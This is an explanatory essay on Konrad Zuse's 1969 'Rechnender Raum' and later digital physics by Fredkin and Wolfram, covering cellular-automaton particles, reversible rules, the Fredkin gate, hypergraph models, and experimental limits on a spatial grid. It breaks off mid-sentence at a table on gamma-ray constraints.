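# Konrad Zuse's "Rechnender Raum" (1969) and the simulation hypothesis

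## What Zuse proposed and how his model works

*Rechnender Raum* (*Calculating Space*) is a short 1969 book in which the German computer builder Konrad Zuse asked whether the universe is a computation. He pictured space as a grid of simple cells that repeatedly compute their next states from their present ones, and he proposed that particles are patterns travelling through this grid. The book is an early work of digital physics, a family of proposals that the universe is fundamentally a discrete computation. Many people also describe it as an early form of the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation someone made.

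Zuse (1910–1995) was a civil engineer. In the mid-1930s he worked as a stress analyst for the Henschel aircraft company. The job required a great deal of arithmetic, so he began building machines in his parents' living room in Berlin to do it for him. His Z3 of 1941, built from telephone relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), was the world's first fully automatic, program-controlled computer, according to the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek, Germany's national library. An air raid destroyed it. The next machine, the Z4, survived the war because it was moved out of Berlin. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Konrad Zuse*, it went first to Göttingen, then to Hinterstein, a village in the Bavarian Allgäu, and in 1950 to the technical university ETH in Zurich.

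Zuse couldn't build anything in Hinterstein, so he wrote instead. One of his subjects was causality, including whether each state of the world determines the next and what that would mean for free will. He later recalled that it suddenly occurred to him that "the universe could be conceived as a gigantic computing machine", a recollection Adrian German and Hector Zenil quote in their afterword to *Calculating Space* (2012), the re-edited English text of his book. He was thinking of the relay chains in his calculators. When the first relay is triggered, it switches the second, which switches the third, and so the impulse moves down the chain while each relay stays in place. He thought a quantum of light must travel in the same way.

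Zuse did not publish the idea until more than twenty years later. He had trouble finding a publisher for a book so far outside accepted physics, until a Dr. Schuff at the Vieweg press took it on and suggested printing a summary first. The summary appeared in 1967 as a nine-page article in the journal *Elektronische Datenverarbeitung*, under the same title as the book. The book followed in 1969. MIT commissioned an English translation, published in 1970, while the computer scientist Edward Fredkin was running its Project MAC.

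### Automata, and the question of the book

An automaton here means a system that passes from one definite state to the next by a fixed rule. For example, a mechanical counter showing 41 will show 42 next. An automaton is finite if it has a limited number of possible states, and autonomous if it runs without inputs once started. A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each of which updates in steps based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The concept came from the mathematician John von Neumann, and *Computational universes* credits it with prompting Zuse to ask whether physical space might be a cellular automaton.

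Zuse also borrowed the distinction between analog and digital from engineering. An analog computer, such as a slide rule, represents a number by a physical magnitude such as an angle or a voltage. Between any two values there is another, but accuracy depends on temperature, moisture and other disturbances, so two runs of the same calculation give slightly different results. A digital computer works with numbers of limited length, so it has a largest value and gaps between neighbouring values. It is also inexact, but the same program with the same inputs makes exactly the same errors every time, a fact Zuse relies on heavily later. Some systems are hybrids, such as a signal made of identical pulses whose density can vary smoothly.

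Zuse then asked whether nature is analog, digital or hybrid. He counted classical mechanics as analog, since positions and forces can take any value. Relativity adds a maximum speed but keeps quantities continuous. In quantum theory, some quantities come in fixed amounts, but the formula $E = h\nu$ for a quantum of light fixes only the ratio of energy to frequency, and the energy itself can still take any value. So he called existing quantum physics a hybrid, and observed that nobody yet had a completely digital model. He asked what would follow if *every* physical quantity came in steps.

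Zuse closed the book with a table comparing the three views. The 1970 translators mistranslated a few entries, such as *Schaltalgebra* (switching algebra, the logic of circuits), which they rendered as "counter algebra". The German text of Zuse's 1967 article, *Rechnender Raum*, makes their meaning clear. With those entries corrected and row labels added, the table reads roughly as follows:

| | Classical physics | Quantum mechanics | Calculating Space |
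|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Point mechanics | Wave mechanics | Automaton theory, switching algebra |
| Objects | Particles | Wave-particles | Switching states, digital particles |
| Type | Analog | Hybrid | Digital |
| Mathematics | Analysis | Differential equations | Difference equations and logical operations |
| Values | All continuous | Some quantized | All discrete |
| Limits | None | None except the speed of light | A minimum and maximum for every quantity |
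| Accuracy | Infinite | Uncertainty relation | Limited accuracy of calculation |
| Causality | In both directions of time | Only statistical | Only forwards; probability possible but not necessary |
| Foundation | | An original formula | An original circuit |

Zuse also hoped to explain the probability laws of quantum physics. In 1967 he listed them as explainable by a deterministic structure of space, but in the English text of the book the same entry is a question.

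### A particle in one dimension

To see whether a digital physics could produce anything at all, Zuse made the steps in space and time used in numerical calculation as coarse as he could and examined what remained. Programmers solving an equation numerically, such as one for the flow of gas in a pipe, usually try to make these steps as fine as they can.

Take gas in a straight tube. Put a pressure $p$ on each of a row of points, and a velocity $v$ in each gap between two points. In a real gas a difference in pressure changes the velocity, and a difference in velocity changes the pressure. Zuse kept this much and allowed only whole numbers:

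$$v - \Delta p \Rightarrow v$$
$$p - \Delta v \Rightarrow p$$

Here $\Delta$ means the value on the right minus the value on the left, and the arrow means "becomes". All the velocities change first, and then the pressures change using the *new* velocities.

In a simple case, $p = 1$ at point 1 and $v = 1$ in the gap to its left, with zeros everywhere else. The pressure rises by 1 across that gap, and subtracting this difference takes $v$ there from 1 to 0. The pressure falls by 1 across the gap to the right of point 1, so $v$ there rises from 0 to 1. With these new velocities, point 1 has $v = 0$ on its left and $v = 1$ on its right, so its pressure drops from 1 to 0. Point 2 has $v = 1$ on its left and $v = 0$ on its right, so its pressure rises from 0 to 1. Now $p = 1$ at point 2 and $v = 1$ in the gap to its left, which is the original pattern moved one cell to the right, and it moves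 another cell at each later step.

Zuse called this a digital particle, meaning a pattern of cell states that keeps its form, or repeats it periodically, as it moves through the grid. No material passes from cell to cell, just as only the switching travels along the relay chain. The system's maximum speed is one cell per step, which is also the only speed possible under this rule.

Most patterns behave worse. A pressure of 1 with no velocity beside it becomes pressures of 1, −1, 1 after one step and 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 after two. The total is still 1, but the disturbance never stops spreading, which would not happen in a gas. Zuse saw the fault in his coarse rule, which preserves the totals of $p$ and $v$ but lets the energy grow. Two adjacent pressures of 1, however, split cleanly into two particles that fly apart. Zuse was reminded of quantum mechanics because some configurations are stable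 and others impossible, though the resemblance is weak at this level.

The rule's second problem is that it only adds and subtracts, so particles that meet pass through each other unaffected, and the model has no interactions. Zuse's crude remedy was to limit every value to between −1 and +1, so that 1 + 1 makes 1. The lone pressure pulse now gives off two particles, as it should. The cap also changes some collisions. If two oncoming particles are an odd number of cells apart, they meet on neighbouring points and carry on undisturbed. If the number is even, they land on the same point, where the cap cuts their combined pressure from 2 to 1, and two particles emerge one step late. An observer who could not see the individual cells would find that each outcome happens half the time and might well attribute the difference to chance.

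Zuse also tried a softer gas, in which only a third of each difference counts, rounded to the nearest whole number (so 2/3 becomes 1 and 1/3 becomes 0). This gives a particle that changes shape as it goes:

| Step | $v$, left of point 1 | $p$, point 1 | $v$, between 1 and 2 | $p$, point 2 | $v$, right of point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
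| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After three steps, the pattern from step 0 reappears one cell further on. This particle therefore moves at a third of the speed of the first one, although the cells switch just as fast. Zuse inferred that the speed of light might be well below the speed at which cells pass on their states, without any signal in the model travelling faster than light.

He also noticed that the particle sometimes sits on one point and sometimes on two, so a single snapshot does not always show where it is. He wondered whether this was akin to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely position and momentum can both be defined. Later in the book he tried a neater version, in which a particle has $m$ bits of storage for two quantities. If $n$ bits go to the first, its error is about $2^{-n}$, and the second has $m-n$ bits left and an error of about $2^{-(m-n)}$.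 The product of the errors is about $2^{-m}$ however the bits are divided. This has the form of Heisenberg's relation, but the argument doesn't establish which two quantities should have to share storage, or why the constant should be the one that physicists measure.

### Arrows on a plane

Zuse had more trouble in two dimensions. The simplest rule he considered, in which every cell holding a 1 passes a 1 to each of its four neighbours, soon fills the plane with ones, leaving no room for particles or anything else. So he gave up imitating gases and designed a rule on paper for the purpose.

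Each grid point can hold a horizontal arrow, a vertical arrow, both or neither. An arrow alone on its point moves one point in its own direction at each step. If a horizontal and a vertical arrow share a point, each moves in its own direction, but they swap directions on arrival. For example, if one points right and the other up, the first moves one point right and then points up, while the second moves one point up and then points right. At the next step they meet at the point diagonally across from where they began, again with one pointing right and one up. The pair is a digital particle that moves along the diagonal and repeats every two steps. Zuse got other directions by allowing arrows of different lengths. Lengths in the ratio 5 to 2, for instance, give a particle that moves along the two axes in that ratio and takes seven steps to return to its first form.

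Zuse (1994), in *Discrete Mathematics and Rechnender Raum*, a lecture and report from the year before his death, gives the clearest account of what happens when two diagonal particles meet. They react and produce a new particle only if their paths cross exactly on a grid point. If the paths cross between points, the particles pass without interacting. He compared them to bishops in chess, since a bishop on white squares can never take one on black. A mathematician who watched these particles on a screen without knowing about the grid could only count how often they reacted, and would conclude, Zuse wrote, that "the particles interact with probability one half".

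This is the best part of the model. It is a small but complete example of a world in which every event follows from the one before, yet the inhabitants' most accurate science would be statistical. Zuse hoped it would also explain the correlations that quantum physics finds between distant particles, which is much harder. The model does not show that real quantum probabilities arise this way. Its probability of one half is just the share of diagonals that match, whereas quantum theory correctly predicts probabilities of every size.

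The arrow rule also has a serious flaw. Some arrows get caught in closed loops on four neighbouring points, which Zuse called pockets. Pockets destroy passing particles but are never destroyed themselves, so a cosmos running on this rule would eventually contain only pockets. Zuse rejected the rule as a model of the cosmos for that reason.

### Determinism and entropy

Zuse wanted a world without real chance, but his determinism ran only forward in time. In classical mechanics the present determines both the past and the future, while in most automata it determines only the future. If a cell becomes 1 whenever at least one of two neighbours was 1, the new value alone isn't enough to work out which neighbours were 1. Collisions between arrow particles also lose information. In one example, two particles carrying 6 bits each merge into one carrying 8, so 4 bits are lost. Zuse knew that some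 machines, such as counters, can be traced backwards, but he treated them as special cases.

Under Zuse's one-way rule, two particles can merge, but nothing makes one particle split, so the rule does not explain why real particles and atomic nuclei decay. He suggested two possible triggers, a sort of clock inside the particle or an influence from the surrounding fields at a critical moment, but worked out neither.

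He had a better argument about entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system. In his example, balls fly back and forth between perfectly parallel walls, on paths far enough apart that they never touch. In classical mechanics they keep this order forever, but in modern physics chance deflections gradually disrupt it. When a computer calculates the paths, rounding errors have much the same effect unless the paths line up neatly with the coordinates. The program strictly determines every one of those errors, so disorder can grow in a world without chance. Summaries of the book sometimes credit Zuse with the opposite view, that growing entropy makes no sense in a deterministic universe. In the 1967 article Zuse added that the information in such a universe can never increase, even while its entropy does, because the first state already determines everything that comes later.

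He also used the argument against classical physics. A classical world can run exactly backwards as well as forwards only if its quantities have infinitely many decimal places, which requires an infinite amount of information in every region of space, however small. No computer could calculate such a world even in principle, and Zuse asked whether physicists are entitled to assume a model of nature like that. His question doesn't prove the model wrong, since nature may not be computable, but much of the book's appeal rests on it.

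### The universe as a finite machine

If space is finite and each cell has a finite number of states, the whole universe is a finite automaton. Because such a machine has a limited number of states, it must, if left to itself, eventually return to one it has already been in. Its fixed rule then makes it repeat the same cycle forever. Zuse called this consequence "somewhat disillusioning" and went on to do the calculations.

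Zuse took the universe to be about $10^{41}$ elementary lengths across, with an elementary length of $10^{-13}$ cm, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus. (The English text has "10 million light years" here, which must be a slip, since the figures come to $10^{28}$ cm, or about 10 billion light years.) That makes about $10^{123}$ little cubes. With a single bit in each, the universe has $2^{10^{123}}$ possible states, which he regarded as a lower limit. He assumed the universe was some $10^{41}$ ticks old. The number of ticks has 42 digits, while the number of states has about $3 \times 10^{122}$ digits, so the universe can have passed through only a vanishing fraction of its states. It has most likely not completed one cycle, and the theorem, though correct, has no consequence that anyone could ever check.

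A finer grid makes these numbers larger, but Zuse saw a limit to how fine it could plausibly be. The physicist Fritz Bopp, who had independently arrived at the idea of a lattice of space, favoured a length of around $10^{-56}$ cm. In an appendix to the article *Rechnender Raum*, Zuse objected that such a fine grid would leave room for another cosmos inside one elementary length, and he found this implausible.

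The theorem about cycles holds only for a machine without inputs. Zuse noted that the universe meets this condition if one excludes any influence from a larger world outside it. In the article he had already described the cosmos as a great computing machine that nothing outside can affect. He describes no programmer in either text, and no second computer for the universe to run on. Space does the calculating, as the title indicates, and it calculates whatever happens in it. *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012) has the same reading, in which the universe is computed "by the universe itself". When Zuse writes about simulation, he means the calculations that physicists do on their own machines.

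Zuse stressed at the end of the book that he had done his experiments with pen and paper, and that somebody would have to continue them on modern computers. The computer scientist Carl Adam Petri, who later worked with him on the idea for more than three years, recalled that the machines of the time were too weak to test it. In *Rechnender Netzraum*, Petri also recalled arguing with Zuse, who refused to introduce randomness, which he thought led nowhere. Petri complained that a cellular automaton hides all of physics in each cell's program, like DNA that no one can analyse, with no direct link to the quantities that physicists measure.

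That complaint seems fair, because Zuse designed his rules to produce particles and no known law of physics follows from them. In 1969 he acknowledged that his examples were far removed from physical laws and that a grid is hard to reconcile with relativity and with the sameness of all directions in space. Twenty-five years later he had extended the arrow particles to three dimensions, where they come in left-handed and right-handed versions, but he still described the computing cosmos as "far from having a solid foundation".

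## What Fredkin and Wolfram changed

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was a programmer, not a physicist. He dropped out of Caltech, flew fighter planes for the US Air Force, and learned to program in 1956 after it sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. He later became rich from a company he founded, whose machines read data from film. MIT made him a full professor although he had no degree. He came to believe, independently of Zuse, that the universe is a cellular automaton.

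It is hard to say when Fredkin first thought of the universe as a computation. He told the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram that he had simulated cellular automata in 1961. In *Programmer of the Universe*, a memoir written after Fredkin's death, Wolfram concluded from Fredkin's papers that this was almost certainly wrong. Wolfram did find a 25-page manuscript from 1969 in which Fredkin suggested that the universe might be a simulation on a giant computer and described three-dimensional grids of cells called "spatial automata". Fredkin heard about Zuse late that year. He probably wrote the manuscript before reading Zuse, because it doesn't use the established term "cellular automaton", which appears in Zuse's book. Zuse was clearly first in print, with his 1967 article.

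Fredkin was excited by the discovery, invited Zuse to MIT, and arranged for Project MAC, a computing laboratory there, to have the book translated. In their afterword to Zuse's book, German and Zenil write that Fredkin commissioned the translation while he was the laboratory's director. But the translation is dated February 1970, and Fredkin was director from 1971 to 1974, according to World Science Festival's *Edward Fredkin*, so he must have arranged it as a professor.

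How much Fredkin took from the book is also unclear. Hayes, in *Computational Creationism*, described him as pursuing Zuse's idea "with even greater vigor", but when Fredkin mentioned Zuse to Wolfram, he mostly said that people had found both men's ideas kooky.

In May 1981 Fredkin co-organised a conference at MIT on the physics of computation. Zuse complained in his autobiography that the participants mainly discussed the physical limits of computer hardware and dealt "only marginally" with what he considered the deeper question of how far computation can explain physical processes. Fredkin may have sympathised, since he had wanted to call the conference "Physics and Computation" until the physicist Richard Feynman objected.

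### Making the rule reversible

Fredkin's main correction to Zuse's model addressed the information lost when particles merge. The known laws for atoms and molecules preserve information, so one could in principle run the motion backwards and recover the past. Fredkin therefore wanted a reversible update rule, meaning one in which every state has exactly one predecessor.

He found a general way to make one. Let $c_t$ be the state of a cell at step $t$, let $N_t$ be the states of the cells around it, and let $f$ be any update rule at all. Instead of using the result of $f$ directly, subtract the state the cell had one step earlier:

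$$c_{t+1} = f(N_t) - c_{t-1}$$

The subtraction wraps around like a clock, so with two states $0 - 1 = 1$. To run the system backwards, rearrange the equation:

$$c_{t-1} = f(N_t) - c_{t+1}$$

This works even if $f$ itself destroys information. Take the rule that a cell becomes 1 if at least one of its two neighbours was 1. Used directly, it turns 0100010 and 0101010 into the same row, 1010101, so the difference between them is lost. With the subtraction, and with a single 1 at step 1, the same rule gives:

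| Step | Cells 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

Cell 4 is 0 at step 3 because both its neighbours were 1 at step 2, so $f$ gives 1, and cell 4 was 1 at step 1, so the result is $1 - 1 = 0$. The two ones move apart, leaving zeros between them. The whole history can be recovered from steps 3 and 4 alone. Applying $f$ to step 3 gives 1010101, and subtracting step 4 gives 0010100, which is step 2. Repeating this gives each earlier step.

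The next row now depends on the two rows before it, so each cell has to store its previous value as well as its present one. Mathematicians had studied reversible cellular automata since the 1950s, but Wolfram doubts that Fredkin knew this. Fredkin's version grew out of a short program that drew near-circles on a screen. He found that the program could be run backwards for the same reason as the automaton.

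In *Finite Nature* (1992), Fredkin turned reversibility into a proposed law of nature, the conservation of information. A finite machine with a reversible rule always moves around a closed cycle. If the cycle has $n$ states, the conserved quantity is $\log_2 n$. This strengthens Zuse's result for a finite universe, which could pass through states that never recur before entering its cycle. Fredkin's universe would eventually return to its first state.

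None of this proves that the bottom level of nature is reversible. Ordinary computers discard information all the time and can still simulate reversible billiard balls. The journalist Robert Wright raised the possibility of an irreversible bottom level with Fredkin for his profile *Did the Universe Just Happen?* (1988). Fredkin granted it but called such an arrangement "aesthetically obnoxious".

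### The Fredkin gate

The second difficulty was that most people in the field thought computing had to destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer had shown that destroying information in this way unavoidably gives off heat. If every computation did so, a universe that computes would constantly lose energy somewhere.

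Fredkin's answer is the gate now named after him, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first bit is a control and always passes through unchanged. The other two bits swap places if the control is 1 and stay put if it is 0. A second pass through the gate undoes the first, so no information is lost.

The gate can still do ordinary logic. With $a$ as the control, $b$ as the second input and 0 as the third, the third output is $a$ AND $b$. If $a$ is 1, the swap sends $b$ to the third output, and if $a$ is 0, the third output stays 0. The three outputs together are enough to recover the inputs. Networks of these gates, with some inputs held constant, can carry out any logical operation.

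Fredkin published the gate in 1982 with Tommaso Toffoli, a physicist he had brought to MIT. He also imagined a machine that would do the same thing with billiard balls. A ball in a given place at a given time counts as a 1, and no ball as a 0. The balls calculate by bouncing off fixed mirrors and each other, and running the machine backwards recovers the inputs. The machine needs perfectly hard balls and no friction, so it isn't practical to build. But Norman Margolus, also in the MIT group, then found a simple reversible cellular automaton, with only two states per cell, that reproduces the balls' motion exactly.

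This work advanced on Zuse's by showing that a grid of very simple cells can preserve all information, contain moving and colliding particles, and still perform any computation. It removed an objection to digital physics but gave no positive reason to think that our universe works this way.

### Finite nature and "Other"

Fredkin based his case on an assumption he called finite nature, which holds that every quantity in physics, including space and time, is discrete, and that any small volume of space and time contains a finite amount of information. He supported it with earlier discoveries that matter consists of atoms, electric charge comes in units, light comes in photons, and angular momentum comes in fixed steps. Fredkin (1992), in *A New Cosmogony*, noted that nobody has verified that a physical quantity is continuous.

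This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fredkin admits in the same paper that it is hard even to propose a test that would show a quantity to be continuous. If no experiment could show this, we learn little from the fact that none has. Andrii Synytsia (2026), in *Epistemological Aspects of Edward Fredkin's Digital Cosmology*, adds that the theory itself may never be testable, since an exact model of a physical system would need about as much computing power as the system has.

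Like Zuse, Fredkin wanted determinism, and he explained why the world would still look random. Each cell's next state follows strictly from its neighbours, but over time influences reach it from everywhere. He estimated that any bit depends on about half of all the bits in the history of the universe. No observer inside the universe could collect that information, so the bit would pass any test for randomness. He called this "unknowable determinism".

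Fredkin differed most from Zuse on where the computer is. In Zuse's book, space does the calculating and there is nothing else. Fredkin thought that space, time, matter and energy all result from the computation, so the machine that produces them can't be among them. He compared it to a computer that simulates the air in a wind tunnel. The computer is not made of the simulated air and is not in the tunnel. He called the place where the machine runs "Other".

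Nobody in the universe could find out what kind of computer runs it. A universal computer with enough memory can imitate any other computer, so the same rule would produce the same physics on any universal computer. Fredkin told Wright that carbon atoms are particular configurations of bits, whatever the bits are made of.

Fredkin also thought that Other solved the puzzle of how something can come from nothing. In his view, energy is conserved in our universe because of the rule it runs on. Other may have different laws, perhaps without beginnings or endings, so he declared the question of its origin empty. That conclusion doesn't follow, because he showed only that Other might not need an origin. Landauer complained of an infinite regress, and compared the theory to the story of the woman who says that the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

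Fredkin also asked what the computation might be for. He took the universe to be 20 billion light years in radius and allowed a generous $10^{12}$ cells for every cubic fermi (a fermi is $10^{-13}$ cm), which gives about $3 \times 10^{136}$ cells. But if cells are as small as the Planck length, $1.6 \times 10^{-33}$ cm, that many would fit in a ball 30 million kilometres in radius, and the ball could run through the large-scale history of the universe in 100 seconds. The real universe would therefore have about $10^{63}$ times more computing capacity than it seems to need. Zuse had objected to Bopp's even finer lattice on similar grounds and concluded that the grid must be coarser. Fredkin considered a coarser grid too, but he also suggested that the universe we know may be incidental to whatever the machine is really computing.

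Fredkin argued that even a being clever enough to build such a machine would have to run every step to get the answer, because there is no shortcut for computations in general. He was less clear about whether such a being exists. He told Wright that he made no assumptions about who had the question, but also that the universe seemed likely to be the consequence of something he "would call intelligent".

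### Wolfram's experiments with simple rules

Wolfram, who had started out in particle physics, first met Fredkin in January 1982 at a meeting on Fredkin's private island in the Caribbean. Wolfram had begun working on cellular automata the year before, running rules on a computer to see what they did, whereas Fredkin wanted to design the rule of the universe.

The simplest cellular automata Wolfram studied use a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's new state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Fredkin had reached these rules in his 1969 manuscript. He kept only the eight that treat left and right alike and 0 and 1 alike, and tried to work out their behaviour by thought alone.

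That filter would have removed the most important rule of all, Rule 110:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name. The rule produces patterns that travel along the row of cells and collide, which are digital particles in Zuse's sense. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram in the 1990s, proved that Rule 110 is universal. Although the rule fits on one line and nobody designed it for computing, it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row.

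Wolfram also argued that for many simple rules, the only way to learn the outcome is to run every step. He called this computational irreducibility, and Fredkin used the same point to explain why anyone would bother to run a universe. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day. A general shortcut for a universal system can't exist, because it would speed up every other computation too. For most individual rules, however, irreducibility is a conjecture, supported by the fact that nobody has found a shortcut.

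### From a grid to a network

Wolfram never accepted that the universe is a cellular automaton, and says he told Fredkin so countless times. He thought a fixed grid of cells didn't fit twentieth-century physics. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he proposed keeping the simple rules but replacing the grid with a network of points and connections. Space would be this network, and the rules would change the network itself.

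The points have no positions, so geometry has to come from the connections. The distance between two points is the smallest number of links between them. The dimension depends on how the number of points within $r$ links of a given point grows with $r$. If it grows like $r^2$, the network behaves like a surface, and if it grows like $r^3$, like ordinary space.

In 2020 Wolfram launched the Wolfram Physics Project, which uses hypergraphs, networks in which one connection can join more than two points. One of its example rules needs only pairs:

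$$\{x,y\},\ \{x,z\} \rightarrow \{x,z\},\ \{x,w\},\ \{y,w\},\ \{z,w\}$$

In words: find two connections that start at the same point, remove the first, keep the second, and link all three points to a new one. Suppose the network is just $\{1,2\}, \{1,3\}$. Then $x$ is 1, $y$ is 2, $z$ is 3, and the new point $w$ is 4. After one step the network is

$$\{1,3\},\ \{1,4\},\ \{2,4\},\ \{3,4\}$$

Points 1 and 2 used to be neighbours. Now the shortest path between them goes through point 4, so the distance has doubled. The rule changed the distance by rebuilding the space, without moving anything through it. Repeating such steps many times produces large networks, in which particles would have to be persistent tangles.

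A rule can usually be applied in several places, and no global clock determines the order. Wolfram and his collaborators argue that for some rules the order does not affect which events cause which, and that special relativity follows from this. With further assumptions, they also derive equations like those of general relativity. They have not found a rule that produces our universe.

The reception has been cool. *Cosmic Computer* (Davidson 2002), a newspaper report on the dispute over Wolfram's book, quotes the physicist Leo Kadanoff, who praised the book's clarity but saw no new calculations and no "comparison with experiment". Fredkin and others accused Wolfram of taking credit for older ideas. Part of that quarrel rested on a misunderstanding, since Fredkin told people that Wolfram also thought the universe was a cellular automaton. The 2020 project drew an objection similar to Kadanoff's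 from the MIT physicist Daniel Harlow, who told *Scientific American* that its successes were at best qualitative, whereas experiments confirm existing physics to many decimal places. No version of digital physics has yet made a new prediction that an experiment has confirmed.

Wolfram hopes to find evidence of discrete space in something like rounding errors in the equations of spacetime. The computer scientist John McCarthy had once suggested that Fredkin look for rounding errors in physics. Fredkin scoffed and accused McCarthy of imagining an IBM 709 in the sky.

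Wolfram's view of what runs the computation is closer to Zuse's than to Fredkin's. He told Davidson that natural principles are enough, and he declined to posit an intelligence behind them. Fredkin told the same reporter that he was open to the idea that our reality runs on some alien creature's computer, but he also insisted that a bit "is reality", not a simulation of it.

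## Where a universe on a grid conflicts with physics

Zuse and Wolfram both saw that a fixed grid fits badly with known physics. It singles out certain directions in space and a state of rest. Quantum physics adds two difficulties. Distant particles show correlations that a classical grid can't produce, and the weak nuclear force acts only on particles of one handedness, which are very hard to represent on a grid.

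### Preferred directions

As far as anyone can measure, the laws of physics are the same in every direction, but on a square grid they would depend on direction. If each cell passes a signal to its four neighbours, the signal needs 10 steps to travel 10 cell widths along an axis, but about 14 steps to travel the same distance along a diagonal. The region it can reach is therefore a diamond, and making the cells smaller doesn't change that shape.

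Other grids only replace the diamond with another shape. In *Velocity Polytopes of Periodic Graphs and a No-Go Theorem for Digital Physics* (2011), the mathematician Tobias Fritz proved that the possible velocities on any regularly repeating network fill a shape with flat faces and corners, not a sphere.

Fritz's theorem is about which velocities are possible. Slow, large-scale motion can still be the same in all directions, as physicists found when they used cellular automata to simulate fluids. In the HPP model of 1973, named after Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau, particles move along a square grid, and two that meet head-on leave at right angles. The resulting fluid flows differently along the axes than along the diagonals. In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau used a hexagonal grid instead. Individual particles move in only six directions, but at large scales the flow is the same in every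 direction.

How a fluid simulated on a grid carries momentum depends on a sum over the grid's directions, in which each direction contributes $\cos^4$ of its angle to the flow. With four directions, the sum is 2 for flow along an axis and 1 for flow along a diagonal, so the fluid behaves differently depending on which way it moves. With six, the sum is 9/4 at every angle. No regular three-dimensional lattice has enough symmetry to make the sum independent of angle, so modellers used a four-dimensional lattice and projected it down to three dimensions.

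This is a good reply for anything that averages over many cells. Zuse similarly hoped for rules that would hide the grid except at very high energies. But the reply doesn't help his digital particles, which cross the grid one by one in a limited set of directions. To avoid the problem, a particle would have to be something like a wave spread over many cells.

### A state of rest

Lorentz invariance is the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, so none is at absolute rest. On a grid, an observer who stays on the same cell is at absolute rest. Zuse thought this almost impossible to avoid. He also disliked the principle itself, because for every moving observer it allows another who moves just as fast relative to the first, and so on without end, which he called a "monstrosity".

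A universe on a grid could have a state of rest without anyone noticing. *Computational universes* describes a one-dimensional automaton with observers who drift across the cells and set their clocks by exchanging signals. In one case, a signal takes three ticks to reach the far clock and one tick to return. The observers can't see the cells, so they assume each trip took two ticks and adjust a clock to match. Observers who do this consistently arrive at approximately Einstein's formulas for space and time, but the formulas fail near the size of a cell.

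How they fail is easiest to see with a wave on a row of points a distance $a$ apart, with time left continuous. Let $u_n$ be the height of the wave at point $n$. Each point is pulled towards the average of its neighbours:

$$\frac{d^2u_n}{dt^2} = \frac{c^2}{a^2}\,(u_{n+1} - 2u_n + u_{n-1})$$

Now try a wave $u_n = \cos(kna - \omega t)$, where $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. It solves the equation if

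$$\omega = \frac{2c}{a}\sin\frac{ka}{2}$$

A pulse travels at the speed $d\omega/dk$, which is

$$v = c\cos\frac{ka}{2} \approx c\left(1 - \frac{(ka)^2}{8}\right)$$

Long waves travel at almost exactly $c$, and short ones lag behind:

| Wavelength, in grid spacings | Speed, as a fraction of $c$ |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.999995 |
| 100 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 |

On a cubic grid, the lag also depends on direction. It is a third as large along the cube's diagonal as along an axis.

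Zuse wrote that very energetic particles, which have very short wavelengths, might be subject to a "miscalculation" of space, and he thought this could explain their unusual behaviour. By 1994 he had acknowledged that even the most powerful accelerators had shown no violation of the standard rules.

### What cosmic rays and gamma rays allow

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, assumed that the universe runs on a cubic grid like the ones physicists use to calculate the strong nuclear force. On a grid with spacing $a$, a particle's energy can be no higher than roughly $\hbar c/a$. Cosmic rays, which can have far more energy than particles in accelerators, reach about $10^{11}$ GeV. Their numbers fall off near that energy, as expected if protons lose energy in collisions with the microwave background. The grid must allow particles with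 at least that much energy, so its spacing can be no larger than about $10^{-27}$ m.

The figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Beane and colleagues put the expected fall-off at $6 \times 10^{20}$ eV, while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of other civilisations, puts it near $5 \times 10^{19}$ eV. The limit is still severe. Zuse used a length of $10^{-15}$ m to estimate the number of cells in the universe, though he expected the real grid to be finer. Fredkin's "generous" $10^{12}$ cells per cubic fermi would be $10^{-19}$ m apart, still about a hundred million times too coarse for a grid of this kind.

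If the spacing were close to the limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. That would be striking evidence for a grid, but it wouldn't show that anyone had built it. A simulation's grid could also go undetected. Beane and colleagues assumed that the simulators used the known method that needs the least computation, and they noted that better methods would hide most of the other effects they looked for.

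Astronomers can test the lag directly with gamma rays. On 9 October 2022, the LHAASO observatory in China recorded more than 64,000 photons from the brightest gamma-ray burst ever seen. The light had travelled for about two billion years, so even a tiny difference in speed would have separated the high-energy photons from the others. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2024) found no significant delay. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from GRB 221009A Using the DisCan Method* (Xi and Shu, 2025) reanalysed the burst with a different statistical method.

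Both papers state their results as an energy scale $E_{QG}$, which would be infinite if there were no effect. They distinguish a linear effect, in which the lag grows with a photon's energy, from a quadratic one, in which it grows with the energy squared. The row of points above has a quadratic lag. Converting the limits for slower high-energy photons into grid spacings gives:

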